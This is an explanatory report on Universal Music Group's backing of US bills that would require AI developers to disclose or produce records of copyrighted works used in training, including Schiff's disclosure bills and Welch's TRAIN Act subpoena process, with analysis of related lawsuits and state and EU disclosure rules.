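# Universal Music Group's Support for AI Training Transparency Bills in Congress

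## What has Universal asked Congress for, and which bills has it backed?

Universal Music Group (Universal) is the largest music company in the world. It owns record labels, which release recordings, and a music publisher, which manages the rights in songs. Since 2023, Universal has asked Congress to let copyright owners find out which works developers used to train generative AI models. Developers are the companies and people who build or substantially modify these models.

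Members of Congress have proposed two approaches to AI training transparency. Adam Schiff's bills, the Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act of 2024 and the Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting (CLEAR) Act of 2026, would make developers file public notices with the US Copyright Office. Senator Peter Welch's Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act, which dates from 2024, would let an individual copyright owner obtain a subpoena, a legal order to produce records. Universal is named as an endorser of the TRAIN Act. The published endorsement lists for Schiff's two bills include Universal's trade associations but not Universal itself.

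### Training, copying and fair use

A generative AI model learns from a large collection of existing text, images or audio, called its training dataset. Universal's general counsel, Jeffrey Harleston (2024), explained the process for music in a letter to the Copyright Office. A developer first copies recordings from digital sources, then removes duplicates and poor-quality files. The model is something like an equation with a huge number of adjustable parameters. Training adjusts them repeatedly so that the model's output gets closer to what a prompt asks for, such as an upbeat 1980s pop song. Some developers then make more copies to fine-tune the model on further recordings, perhaps to imitate a particular artist. Chatbot developers do much the same with text, including song lyrics.

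The copying creates the legal problem. US copyright law gives owners the exclusive right to reproduce their works, and a commercial recording usually carries two copyrights, one in the song and one in the recorded performance. A developer who copies a single audio file without permission may therefore infringe both. *Written Testimony of Jeff Harleston* (2023) lists two other possible violations: "stream-ripping" (extracting audio from a streaming service) and removing the ownership information attached to a file.

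Developers answer that their copying is fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying of protected works without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it was taken, and the effect on the market for the original. Udio, an AI music generator that Universal sued in 2024, argued that its copies were only an intermediate step, invisible to the public, toward new music that does not infringe. Harleston replied in his letter that the cases Udio relied on involved things like search engines, plagiarism checkers and compatible software, which did not replace the works copied, whereas music generators flood the market with substitutes.

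Courts had still not settled whether AI training is fair use in late November 2026, as Giella (2026) reported in *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions*. Copyright owners won an important appeal that September, when the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a fair use defense from Ross Intelligence, which had copied short legal summaries from the research service Westlaw to train a rival search tool. Two music industry trade bodies had filed a joint brief supporting the winning side, according to Music Business Worldwide's *US appeals court rejects ‘fair use’ defense over AI training* (2026). But the Third Circuit stressed that this was not a generative AI case, as Law360 noted in *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Its rulings also bind only the lower courts in its region, and Universal filed its suits against AI companies elsewhere.

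One of those suits, which Universal brought in 2023 with the publishers Concord and ABKCO, accuses Anthropic of infringing song lyrics. Anthropic has asked the judge to find that training its Claude models on millions of lyrics was fair use. She heard arguments on October 21, 2026 and did not rule that day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Seeks Fair-Use Ruling on Claude's Training With Song Lyrics* (2026). At another hearing, she called Anthropic's fair use arguments "slippery," as Law360 reported in *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. A New York court is considering the same defense in a group of cases against OpenAI. Harfield (2026), in *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from November 2026*, counted eight new AI copyright cases that month.

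A disclosure law would change how a songwriter finds out that a developer has copied her song, but it would not settle the fair use question, and she would still have to beat that defense. At present, if a developer keeps its training dataset secret, her main legal route to it is discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant records. Universal complained to Congress about discovery.

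### Three requests to the Senate

Harleston testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on intellectual property on July 12, 2023. The committee's hearing page, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2023), lists the other witnesses as an illustrator, a law professor and executives from Adobe and Stability AI. A few months earlier, an AI-generated imitation of two Universal artists, Drake and The Weeknd, had gone viral, and much of the testimony was about cloned voices.

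Harleston's first request was for a federal right of publicity, which would let people control the use of their name, image, likeness or voice. About half the states have such a law, and he wanted one rule for the whole country. His third request was for labels on content generated entirely by AI.

Harleston's second request, which the later bills take up, was that developers keep records of where their training material came from, including any licenses, and that copyright owners be able to inspect those records without filing a lawsuit. He told the hearing that litigation is slow and expensive, and that for an individual creator the expense is "truly an insurmountable roadblock." He also thought that a market in licenses could hardly develop while nobody could see who was using what. In his view, this problem needed legislation, though some of the industry's other problems did not. Until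 a law arrived, he suggested, senators could ask AI companies about their training data whenever the companies visited them.

Senator Mazie Hirono doubted that developers could practically get permission for every work they use, given how much data the models need. Harleston answered that digital platforms already license "millions and millions of songs every week," according to Music Business Worldwide. That is decent evidence that licensing is practical for music, where a few large companies control much of the catalog and each track carries standard identifiers. It is much weaker evidence for the blog posts and forum comments that fill a chatbot's training dataset.

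### The "Catch-22"

After the hearing Senator Thom Tillis, the subcommittee's senior Republican, sent Harleston written questions. One asked about the benefits and disadvantages of making AI companies keep public records of everything their models ingest. The reply, in *Questions from Senator Tillis for Jeffrey Harleston*, contains Universal's fullest argument for disclosure. It runs like this:

1. To enforce a copyright, an owner must prove that someone violated it.
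2. Most training datasets are closed to outsiders, so the proof sits with the developer.
3. The owner can force the developer to hand it over only through discovery, which happens inside a lawsuit.
4. Without proof of a violation, the owner cannot start the lawsuit.

So owners can't sue without proof that they can get only by suing. Harleston called this an "untenable 'Catch-22'" and asked Congress to fix it. He also argued for keeping records because developers would be more likely to ask permission first if they expected others to read the records, and because people who use a model could judge what had gone into it.

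Tillis also asked when a company should be excused from publishing its records, and Harleston replied that it never should be. Developers sometimes argue that the contents of a training dataset are a trade secret, meaning commercially valuable information that a company keeps confidential. Harleston said that such arguments "do not hold water," because the potential for bias, misinformation and harm to copyright owners was too great. He did not deny that a rival might profit from seeing a developer's list of sources, and he did not consider letting copyright owners inspect the records in confidence. His answer also went further than his testimony, which had asked that copyright owners be able to inspect records. He now wanted everything a model ingests made available, "especially to rightsholders" but apparently to the public too.

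Steps 1 to 3 of the Catch-22 argument are broadly right, but step 4, taken literally, is wrong. Federal courts require proof later in the case, not when a plaintiff files a complaint. Under two Supreme Court decisions, *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) and *Ashcroft v. Iqbal* (2009), the complaint must allege enough facts to make the claim plausible. Bare suspicion is not enough, but a reasonable inference from known facts can be.

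In the same testimony in which he asked for access to training records, Harleston told senators "we know" that some AI models had trained on Universal's recordings and lyrics. Within months, Universal and other publishers sued Anthropic. In April 2024, Universal met Copyright Office staff and demonstrated two music generators, Udio and Suno. Universal had not seen either service's training data, but it argued in *Ex parte meeting regarding the Copyright Office’s Notice of Inquiry* (2024) that they "must have trained" on its recordings and lyrics because the results sounded so much like well-known artists. Universal and other record companies sued both services that year. Music Business Worldwide reported in *Music industry backs new ‘TRAIN Act’ requiring transparency* that in all three cases the music companies worked hard to show similarities between the models' output and their own works.

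This worked rather well against Suno. In its answer to the complaint, Suno said that it had trained on "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" accessible on the open internet, so the record companies got that admission without needing discovery.

A weaker version of the Catch-22 argument holds, and it applies more to small owners than to Universal. A plaintiff can infer training from a model's output when the output is recognizable and the plaintiff's catalog is famous. Harleston made a related point in 2024, when he argued that Universal's recordings were no "drop in the bucket" for music generators, which could not imitate popular music convincingly without them. A songwriter's dozen little-known songs may well be a drop in the bucket, and a model may have trained on all of them without ever producing anything that sounds like her. Unless the developer has admitted to taking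 more or less everything, as Suno did, she has little to put in a complaint, and even a plausible complaint costs money to pursue. Harleston's argument at the hearing, about time and expense, is therefore sounder than the Catch-22 he described in writing.

### Who endorsed which bill

Universal's first recorded endorsement of a training-disclosure bill came in November 2024, when Welch introduced the TRAIN Act. His office's press release, *Welch Leads Bill to Protect Musicians, Artists, and Creators* (2024), named 25 supporters, including the three major music companies, Universal, Sony and Warner. Welch reintroduced the bill in July 2025 with three cosponsors, two of them Republicans. *Welch Leads Bipartisan Bill to Protect Musicians, Artists, and Creators* (2025) listed 26 supporters, including Universal and Warner but not Sony.

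The other three lists include no major music company. Schiff's office published two of them, one in its summary of the *Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act* and the other in *Sens. Schiff, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Creators’ Work* (2026), which announced the CLEAR Act from Schiff and Senator John Curtis. The third, for the House version of the TRAIN Act, is in *Dean, Moran Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect Creators from Unauthorized AI Training*, from Congresswoman Madeleine Dean's office. The table also includes three organizations with ties to Universal: the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the National Music Publishers' Association (NMPA) and the Human Artistry Campaign.

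| Bill and year of list | Endorsers | Major music companies | RIAA | NMPA | Human Artistry Campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 disclosure bill (2024) | 22 | None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TRAIN Act, Senate (2024) | 25 | Universal, Sony, Warner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TRAIN Act, Senate (2025) | 26 | Universal, Warner | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TRAIN Act, House (2026) | 19 | None | Yes | No | Yes |
| CLEAR Act (2026) | 34 | None | Yes | Yes | No |

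The RIAA lobbies for record companies, and Universal's labels are members. The NMPA lobbies for music publishers, including Universal's publishing arm. The National Music Publishers' Association (2023) told the Copyright Office that its members account for a "substantial majority" of the market for US copyrighted musical works. Universal also joined the Human Artistry Campaign, a looser coalition formed in early 2023 that had more than 140 member organizations, including unions and athletes' groups, by the time of Harleston's testimony. Harleston told the senators that Universal agreed with the campaign's seven principles, including that transparency is essential to both the success of AI and the protection of creators.

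Universal's trade bodies have praised Schiff's approach. In *Creators Praise Sens. Schiff and Curtis' Bipartisan CLEAR Act* (2026), the RIAA's chief legal officer called the bill "commonsense legislation," and the NMPA's president called it a "massive step" toward the transparency songwriters need. Universal helps fund this lobbying through its membership, but trade bodies speak for their members as a group, and Universal may support the bill more or less strongly than they do.

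A missing name does not amount to opposition either. Universal is absent from the list of supporters for the House TRAIN Act, which came out six months after Universal endorsed the Senate version. The NMPA is also absent, though it had backed the Senate bill twice. Schiff's CLEAR Act list includes a company, Bria, which trains AI models on licensed material, so his office did not limit the list to associations. None of the lists comes with an explanation of who is missing.

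Universal has said little publicly about the bills. Neither of Welch's press releases quotes anyone from the company, although both quote the heads of the RIAA and the NMPA. In its own statements from this period, Universal tended to ask for more than disclosure. At the April 2024 meeting, it urged the Copyright Office to declare that training on copyrighted works is infringement and to recommend amending the Copyright Act to state that owners have the exclusive right to license their works for AI training. That amendment would make it much harder for developers to argue that they can train without permission.

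US law requires companies that lobby the federal government to report each quarter which bills and subjects they raised. Universal's *Lobbying Report* (2024), which its head of public policy, Amy Isbell, signed that July, lists the AI Foundation Model Transparency Act but not Schiff's transparency bill, which was already before the House. A year later, the *Lobbying Report* (2025) had only a general entry for the transparency of AI models. Isbell signed it four days before Welch's office announced the new TRAIN Act.

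Universal's entries were more specific by July 2026. The bills it lobbied on, according to its *Lobbying Report* (2026), included the TRAIN Act (listed as S. 5379, although the current Senate bill is S. 2455), a new AI Foundation Model Transparency Act and the CLEAR Act, which Schiff had introduced five months earlier. The form has no field for whether a company supports or opposes a bill.

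## How would Schiff's bills make developers report what they trained on?

Schiff introduced the *Generative AI Copyright Disclosure Act of 2024* in the House in April 2024. It would require anyone who creates a training dataset for a generative AI system, or significantly alters one, to send a notice to the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The notice would contain "a sufficiently detailed summary of any copyrighted works used" and, if the dataset is already public online, its web address. The Register would put every notice in a public online database.

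The notice would be due 30 days before consumers could use a new system, or 30 days after the law took effect for a system already on the market. Anyone who failed to comply would face a civil penalty of at least $5,000, with no stated maximum. The bill would not give copyright owners a right to sue, and it does not name anyone else to bring a case.

The duty to file falls on whoever made or altered the dataset, which may exempt some developers. If a nonprofit compiled a collection of recordings and a company trained a music generator on it without altering it, the nonprofit would have to file but the company apparently would not. The bill also covers only systems designed for consumers, so a developer that sold its generator only to film studios could argue that it had nothing to report.

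The bill's definition of a copyrighted work, however, is as broad as US copyright law. Original work is copyrighted as soon as someone writes or records it, with no paperwork, so the summary would have to cover forum comments and holiday photos as well as hit songs.

### What the CLEAR Act changed

Schiff, by then a senator, introduced the *Copyright Labeling and Ethical AI Reporting Act* with John Curtis in February 2026. It keeps the notice, the web address and the public database, but now anyone who uses a training dataset to train or release a model has to file, even if someone else compiled the dataset. A developer would have to file 30 days before releasing a model, free or paid, to anyone, or before using it commercially, even if only its own staff use it. The summary from Schiff's office mentions only notices before a "public release," so the bill covers much more than its sponsors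 advertised.

The CLEAR Act leaves some doubt about what happens when a developer retrains an existing model on new material. It ties its deadlines to a model's first use or release and does not define when an updated model becomes a new one. The 2024 bill expressly covered updates to a dataset.

The CLEAR Act covers a much narrower range of works, limited to those registered with the Copyright Office and recordings from before February 15, 1972 that their owners have listed in schedules filed there. (Those older recordings have their own form of federal protection.) This excludes most forum comments, but also songs that were never registered. Large labels and publishers usually register their works, while an amateur may not know that registration exists. The law firm Snell & Wilmer, in *Legislation Watch for AI Developers and Registered Copyright Owners* (2026), expected the limit to encourage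 more owners to register.

A small change in wording may matter more. The 2024 bill required a summary of "any copyrighted works used," which a developer could perhaps satisfy by describing them in bulk. The CLEAR Act requires a summary of "each copyrighted work in the training dataset," which seems to mean an entry for every song. Neither bill defines "sufficiently detailed," which the National Law Review criticized as vague in the 2024 bill, so the Register's regulations would have to define it.

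The CLEAR Act also lets the owner of a registered work sue in federal court if a developer uses the work without filing the notice. The judge may order the developer to stop using the work until it files. The judge may also make the developer pay the owner's legal fees and a penalty of at least $5,000 "for each instance" of failing to submit the notice. The penalty goes to the Copyright Office to offset its running costs. Snell & Wilmer pointed out that the owner would not have to show infringement. A developer therefore could not use fair use as a defense for failing to file the notice.

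But the owner would still have to show that the developer used her work, and the public database wouldn't help her do that if the developer had filed nothing. The TRAIN Act's subpoena is meant to address that problem.

### Working through the dates and the penalties

Both bills would take effect 180 days after enactment and give the Register another 180 days to write regulations.

| Days after enactment | 2024 disclosure bill | CLEAR Act |
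|---|---|---|
| Law takes effect | 180 | 180 |
| Last day for regulations | 360 | 360 |
| Notices due for existing systems or models | 210 | 30 days after the regulations, so 390 at the latest |

Under the 2024 bill, a developer might have had to summarize its whole training dataset 150 days before the Register explained what a summary should contain. The CLEAR Act fixes this for existing models but not for new ones. If a model were first released on day 200, its notice would be due on day 170, ten days before the law took effect and as much as 190 days before the regulations were issued. This is probably a drafting oversight that Congress could easily correct.

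The CLEAR Act caps a developer's total penalties at $2.5 million a year, the equivalent of 500 minimum penalties. It is unclear whether that is a lot, because it depends on what counts as an "instance."

Suppose a developer trains a music generator on 100,000 registered recordings from one large catalog and files no notice. If each recording counts as an instance, the minimum penalties total $500 million, which the cap reduces to $2.5 million, or $25 a recording. If the missing notice counts as a single instance, the minimum penalty for the whole catalog is $5,000, or five cents a recording, though a judge could impose more.

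The wording favors counting penalties by notice, since an instance is when the developer "failed to submit the required notice," and a single notice is supposed to cover the whole dataset. IPWatchdog, an intellectual property news site, paraphrased it as $5,000 "per instance of failed notice" in *CLEAR Act Would Establish Notice Requirements for Copyrighted Works in AI Training Data*. But a cap equal to 500 minimum penalties would be strange if the drafters expected each developer to miss one or two notices a year, so they may have meant to count individual works. The text is also unclear about how to treat a developer that files a notice but leaves some works out.

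On either reading, a large developer could afford the penalty, though $2.5 million could ruin a startup. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 412* (2026), an analysis of a state bill, Anthropic set up a $1.5 billion fund to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. That fund is 600 times the CLEAR Act's yearly cap. The cap covers all owners together, so once one lawsuit reaches it, later suits that year add no penalty.

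A large developer would have to take the court order seriously, since the cap does not limit it. Developers cannot simply remove one song from a trained model, so an order to stop using the song might mean withdrawing the model. The developer could end the order by filing the notice, which is what the law is meant to achieve.

### Can a developer tell which works it has used?

The main practical objection is that nobody can do what the bills require. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, made the fullest version of this objection against a California bill, A.B. 412, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced in 2025. The EFF wrote to a state Senate committee in June 2026 that the bill "demands the impossible."

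EFF argues that a developer with a billion scraped files cannot automatically check them against the Copyright Office's records. In an earlier post, it called the registration system "more like a card catalog than a database." Photographers and newspapers can register works in groups, with little information about each item, and an owner may register a work after the developer has looked for it. On the photo site Flickr, one picture may be registered and the next one not, with nothing on the page to tell them apart.

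BSA, the software industry's trade body, made a related point in *AB 412 Asks Every Company That Uses AI to Answer an Impossible Question* (2026). A registration record generally gives a title, an author, a claimant, a number and a date, but not the work itself, so a developer holding an unlabeled audio file has nothing to compare it with. The Copyright Office issued more than 441,000 registrations in 2023 alone.

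EFF was writing about a version of A.B. 412 that required developers to keep a list of the covered works they knew they had used. Later amendments dropped the list, as the successive digests in CalMatters' *AB 412* show. Under the final version, a copyright owner would identify her works by registration number, and the developer would have 30 days to search its datasets and reply. The CLEAR Act would require a developer to list every registered work in its dataset without being asked, including works it didn't know were there. EFF's objection is therefore stronger against the CLEAR Act than against the final A.B. 412.

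One technical reply is to search with "approximate content fingerprints," a method the California Senate Judiciary Committee described. These are short codes that software computes from the sound or image itself. A compressed or slightly edited copy of a song gives nearly the same code, so the method works even if someone has removed the ownership information. Phone apps that identify songs rely on the same idea. But someone has to supply a reference copy or its fingerprint. A big record company could do this for its whole catalog in a standard format, and Congress could add a procedure for it. It would be much harder for the owners of scattered photographs and essays.

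A cruder option is for a developer to list everything it collected, by file name or web address, and let owners search for their own works. The developer then wouldn't need to work out which files are registered, and the CLEAR Act doesn't forbid a notice that includes too much. The list might be enormous, and it would show competitors exactly where the developer got its data, so companies would surely fight it on trade secret grounds. Still, compliance wouldn't be impossible for a developer that kept its records.

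Some developers did not keep records of what they trained on. BSA noted that developers clean and rebuild datasets repeatedly, that data vendors go out of business, and that California privacy law encourages companies to delete personal data. A business that adapts someone else's model usually never sees the original dataset. These are serious obstacles to reporting on existing models, but they are a poor argument against requiring reports on future ones, since a developer that knows it must report can keep a log as it goes. Snell & Wilmer has already advised developers to consider doing so.

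EFF also worried about the cost of compliance for hobbyists and nonprofits, which usually cannot hire compliance teams as large companies can. California's legislators responded by exempting models that universities and governments develop and use solely for noncommercial research. The CLEAR Act has no such exemption and also covers noncommercial releases, so a graduate student who put a small model online would have to file the same notice as OpenAI.

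The Assembly passed A.B. 412 by 45 votes to 16 in May 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA AB412*, and two Senate committees approved it in June 2026. CalMatters recorded that a Senate committee then held the bill on August 13, which in practice ends a bill for the session.

### What disclosure laws have produced so far

California has a training data law in force, AB 2013. Popular AI (2026) explains in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that developers have had to post a "high-level summary" covering 12 topics since January 1, 2026. These include the sources or owners of their datasets, the number of data points, when the data was collected and whether the developer bought or licensed it. The law applies to systems released since the start of 2022.

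The disclosures made under AB 2013 give little detail. In its summary, OpenAI groups its data into broad categories, including public material, data from partners, information from users and synthetic data, and says collection began around 2018. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also named broad groups. An illustrator might find a source and a range of dates to check in such a summary, but she would not find her drawing listed. AB 2013 does not require a list of works, so these summaries are little evidence of whether developers could produce one.

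xAI is trying to overturn even this. It sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in December 2025, calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime," as Bloomberg Government reported in *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law*. Its case, *xAI v. Bonta*, rests partly on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech, and partly on the claim that forcing a company to reveal trade secrets takes its property. California answers that the summaries are ordinary factual information about a product, and that xAI has not identified any particular secret it would have to publish.

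A federal judge refused in March 2026 to block the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on November 18. One of the judges asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not published a decision by November 28, according to Popular AI.

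The First Amendment also binds Congress, so the CLEAR Act could face the same challenge. It would be harder to defend in one respect, because it would require a summary of each work, while California can argue that its law requires only high-level descriptions.

The European Union's AI Act, which is closer to Schiff's wording, requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish "a sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a form for this summary, meant as a "common minimal baseline." The form requires less detail about licensed data than about other sources, as the law firm Slaughter and May noted, and providers can complete it without listing individual works.

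*GPAI Training Transparency*, a project of the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, collects and grades the summaries. Its researchers found 80, had graded 64 of them, and could find none for another 46 models that they thought needed one. Every graded summary from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta got a D+ for usefulness. The top grades went mostly to smaller European projects such as Pleias and Apertus. Bria, the licensed-data company that endorsed the CLEAR Act, also got an A+ for usefulness on both of its graded models. Developers can clearly write useful summaries if they want to, but those with top grades mostly have less to hide or smaller datasets.

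The EU could not enforce the rule until August 2, 2026, and its AI Office is now investigating compliance, so the grades may improve. Even then, music companies may gain little, because neither Suno nor Udio appears on any of AIAL's lists, perhaps because the duty covers only general-purpose models. Schiff's bills would cover both companies, since they define generative AI models to include those that produce audio.

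## How would the TRAIN Act let an owner demand training records?

Welch's TRAIN Act would let copyright owners request training records without suing first, whereas Schiff's bills rely on developers to report what they used. The current version, the U.S. Senate's *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (2025), would add a section 514 to the Copyright Act. It would apply from the day it became law, without waiting for regulations, and would cover both registered and unregistered works.

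### One request, step by step

A record label that suspects a developer trained a music generator on its recordings would write a subpoena and file it with the clerk of any federal district court, along with a sworn declaration. The label would swear that it has a "subjective good faith belief" that the developer trained on at least one of its works, that it wants the training records to find out whether this happened, and that it will use them only to protect its rights.

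The "subjective" standard is easy to meet. The label's belief must be sincere, but the bill's text doesn't require it to be reasonable. A label would qualify if it heard its singer's phrasing in the generator's output, and apparently also if it had only read about the developer scraping YouTube. A label that holds this belief about one recording can also ask about its whole catalog.

The clerk checks only the paperwork. If the form is right, the clerk must issue the subpoena "expeditiously," and no judge weighs the evidence. The label delivers the subpoena to the developer, which must then "expeditiously disclose" the requested material. The label can request copies of its works that the developer used in training, or records that identify those works "with certainty."

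A judge would get involved only if someone objects to the subpoena or disobeys it. The bill applies the ordinary federal rules on subpoenas for documents, so the developer could ask a judge to cancel or narrow a request that was unduly burdensome or exposed trade secrets. The rules also let a judge hold a recipient in contempt for disobeying without a good excuse.

If the developer fails to comply, the bill creates a rebuttable presumption that the developer "made copies of the copyrighted work." A court in a later lawsuit would assume this was true unless the developer proved otherwise.

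### How much the presumption is worth

The presumption establishes copying, which is only part of an infringement case, and the developer could still win on fair use. For this reason, the law firm AGG calls the bill's teeth "quite dull" in *Knowing Is (Only) Half the Battle*. The firm cites *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by book authors in which Judge William Alsup treated large-scale training as highly transformative, which favors fair use.

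AGG also argues that training is not copying, only evidence of access, and compares a model to a musician who grew up on her parents' records. That argument goes too far, because a developer has to copy files before it can train on them.

The presumption could also be worth more to a large label than AGG allows, because US law sets statutory damages per work. An owner who registered in time can usually claim at least $750 per work, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. If a label asked about 10,000 recordings, the developer ignored the subpoena, the court presumed that it had copied all of them, and fair use failed, the minimum would be $7.5 million. To reduce that, the developer would have to show which recordings it had not used, probably by disclosing the records it had withheld. The developer would no doubt object to a presumption covering all 10,000 recordings, because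 the bill refers to "the copyrighted work," in the singular.

### What changed after 2024

Welch narrowed the bill between the U.S. Senate's 2024 text and the 2025 one.

| Subject | 2024 text | 2025 text |
|---|---|---|
| Who must answer | Anyone who "develops or deploys" a generative model | Those who build, own or substantially modify a model and also curate its training dataset, train it, or supervise that work |
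| Other people's works | No express limit | The owner may ask only about her own works |
| Confidentiality | No duty | The owner may not pass the records on without "proper authorization or consent" |
| Bad-faith requests | No sanctions | A judge may penalize the requester |

The most important change in the 2025 text is its definition of a developer. Under the 2024 text, a video app that ran another company's music generator would have had to answer demands for records about a dataset it had never seen. The 2025 text exempts the app, but the exemption may be too broad, because it also seems to cover companies that only compile datasets for sale. The definition mentions a "third party training dataset curator," but it includes curators only if they also build, own or substantially modify a model.

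Limiting requests to the owner's own works is a smaller change than it appears, because the 2024 text already described the request as one for works "likely owned or controlled" by the requester. In an explainer that year, reported by Complete Music Update, Welch said developers would need to disclose only those works.

The sanctions are weak too. They follow Rule 11, the federal rule against improper court filings, which gives the offender 21 days to withdraw the filing before the other side can ask a judge for a penalty. A requester caught acting in bad faith could probably withdraw the request and pay nothing. A foolish request would not count as bad faith if the requester was sincere.

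Madeleine Dean and Nathaniel Moran introduced the House version in January 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act* (2025), in the copy Dean's office published, differs from the Senate bill only in its sponsors and formal opening.

### The subpoena against online pirates

*Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks (TRAIN) Act of 2025* (2025), a one-page summary from Senator Peter Welch's office, describes the bill as "modeled on the process used for matters of internet piracy." That process comes from section 512(h), which Congress added to the Copyright Act in 1998. It lets a copyright owner get a subpoena from a court clerk to make an internet company identify a customer who may be infringing. As under the TRAIN Act, no judge is needed. The summary doesn't list Universal among the bill's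 supporters, though Welch's press release that month does.

Universal's trade body, the RIAA, used section 512(h) heavily in the early 2000s. It could see the IP addresses of people swapping songs through programs such as KaZaA, but not their names. It got names from internet providers, then sent letters to several hundred people or sued them.

In July 2002, the RIAA served Verizon with a subpoena for the name of a subscriber who was offering about 800 sound files, and later served a second one. Verizon refused to cooperate, but a trial judge ordered it to comply with both. The D.C. Circuit reversed those orders in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Verizon Internet Services* (2003). A request under section 512(h) must include a notice identifying material that the provider can remove or block. Verizon could do neither because the songs were on the subscriber's own computer, so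 the RIAA could not give a valid notice. The court held that such subpoenas work only against companies that store the material on their servers.

The Eighth Circuit reached the same conclusion in 2005, as IPWatchdog noted in *Ninth Circuit Says Copyright Owner Can’t Subpoena Cox for Names of Users* (2025). The Ninth Circuit agreed in August 2025, in a case where a film company wanted the names of 29 Cox customers, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's summary of *In re Subpoena Internet Subscribers of Cox Communications, LLC*.

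That limit would not carry over to the TRAIN Act, which requires no such notice. But the Act's wording could still become outdated, as section 512(h)'s did. Congress wrote that section with files on servers in mind, but within a few years file sharing moved to users' own computers, and the courts refused to extend the section to cover it.

Campbell (2026) reported in *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* that Universal and Sony accuse Suno of finding a roundabout way to train its newest models, v6, on unlicensed music. If a developer trained a new model entirely on music generated by its old one, it could answer a subpoena about the new model by saying that it had used none of a label's recordings. The label might reply that the TRAIN Act's definition of a model includes "any subsequent variation" on an earlier one, and a court would have to decide.

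Verizon also made two constitutional arguments, which the D.C. Circuit did not decide. It argued first that section 512(h) did too little to protect people's right to speak anonymously. That argument would matter less under the TRAIN Act, because the developer would hand over its own records and not a customer's name. Verizon also argued that a federal court has no power to issue a subpoena when no case is pending. An AI developer could make nearly the same argument against the TRAIN Act.

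The older subpoena may also be a poor guide to how quickly AI developers would respond. In a 2021 blog post, *Court Orders Unmasking Subpoena of Alleged Infringers*, the law professor Eric Goldman wrote that companies usually comply with section 512(h) subpoenas automatically. But those companies lose little by handing over a customer's name. An AI developer would be giving up its own business information, and perhaps the evidence for a lawsuit against it, so it has a strong reason to contest the subpoena. A songwriter who turned to the subpoena because she couldn't afford a lawsuit might end up paying a lawyer to enforce it.

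### Deadlines, missing records and confidentiality

The bill doesn't define "expeditiously," but the ordinary subpoena rules partly fill this gap. A subpoena must state when the recipient has to produce the documents, and a judge must cancel one that doesn't allow a reasonable time. So the label would set the date, and the developer could contest it. A fixed period, like the 30 days in California's A.B. 412, would leave less to dispute.

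More seriously, no version of the bill requires developers to keep training records. Universal had asked Congress for such a requirement in 2023, and some people have assumed that the bill includes one. David Israelite, the NMPA's president, said in 2024 that the process "necessitates precise record-keeping standards from AI developers," according to Complete Music Update. Jiaxin Chen, in a post for the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, wrote that developers would be legally required to maintain a complete and traceable record of their training data.

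A subpoena for documents covers only what the recipient has or controls, so a developer that deleted its training dataset two years ago could truthfully reply that it had nothing to hand over. Complete Music Update read the bill's presumption broadly, as applying to a company that could not supply evidence that it had not used the works. On that reading, developers would have a strong reason to keep logs. But the bill's text ties the presumption to disobeying the subpoena. A company with no records has arguably obeyed it, so a cautious developer might delete its data early.

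Existing law limits that tactic somewhat. Courts can punish a company for destroying evidence when it should have expected a lawsuit. A large AI developer could hardly argue in 2026 that it had no reason to expect one, though a small developer might have a stronger case. Congress could close this gap by requiring developers to keep a list of their sources for a set number of years.

An owner who received an empty reply might also be unable to tell whether her songs were absent from the training data or the developer had searched badly, because works are hard to identify in a large dataset. The section-by-section summary from Senator Peter Welch's office describes records that show "whether" a developer used the owner's works, but the bill's text requires disclosure only of works that the developer did use. It does not require a developer to swear that it searched and found nothing.

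The confidentiality duty could also make it harder for the label to sue. Suppose it finds 3,000 of its recordings in the developer's files. Complaints are normally public, but the label "may not disclose the copies or records to any other person" without authorization. Read literally, this could stop it from attaching the list of recordings to its complaint, or even showing the list to an outside expert. The drafters can't have meant to prevent lawsuits, since the label must declare that it wants the records to protect its rights. A judge would probably let the label file the list under seal, and the label could argue that stating a fact it learned is different from disclosing a record. But the bill doesn't specify who can authorize disclosure, so developers could easily raise a procedural objection.

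The confidentiality duty also undercuts one benefit AGG expects from the bill. AGG suggests that consumers and business customers could favor developers with licensed training data if they could see what is in the datasets. They would see very little if every owner had to keep the developers' answers confidential.

### Trade secrets, cost and mass requests

Chen is concerned that datasets and the methods for processing them are often proprietary. The bill addresses this fairly well, because a label would learn which of its own recordings a developer had used, but nothing about the rest of the dataset or how the developer cleaned it. The protection is weaker when one agent acts for many owners, as the RIAA did against Verizon. The bill lets an authorized person make requests on an owner's behalf, so a trade group that filed for all its members could assemble much of a music generator's dataset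 from the replies.

Chen also expects compliance costs to rise significantly. The bill has no exemption for small companies and no limit on the number of requests, and it does not make the requester pay for the search. If 10,000 songwriters each swore a declaration, a developer would have to answer all of them. The sponsors reply that each requester must swear to a good-faith belief, but any songwriter can sincerely believe that a model trained on most of the internet was trained on her songs.

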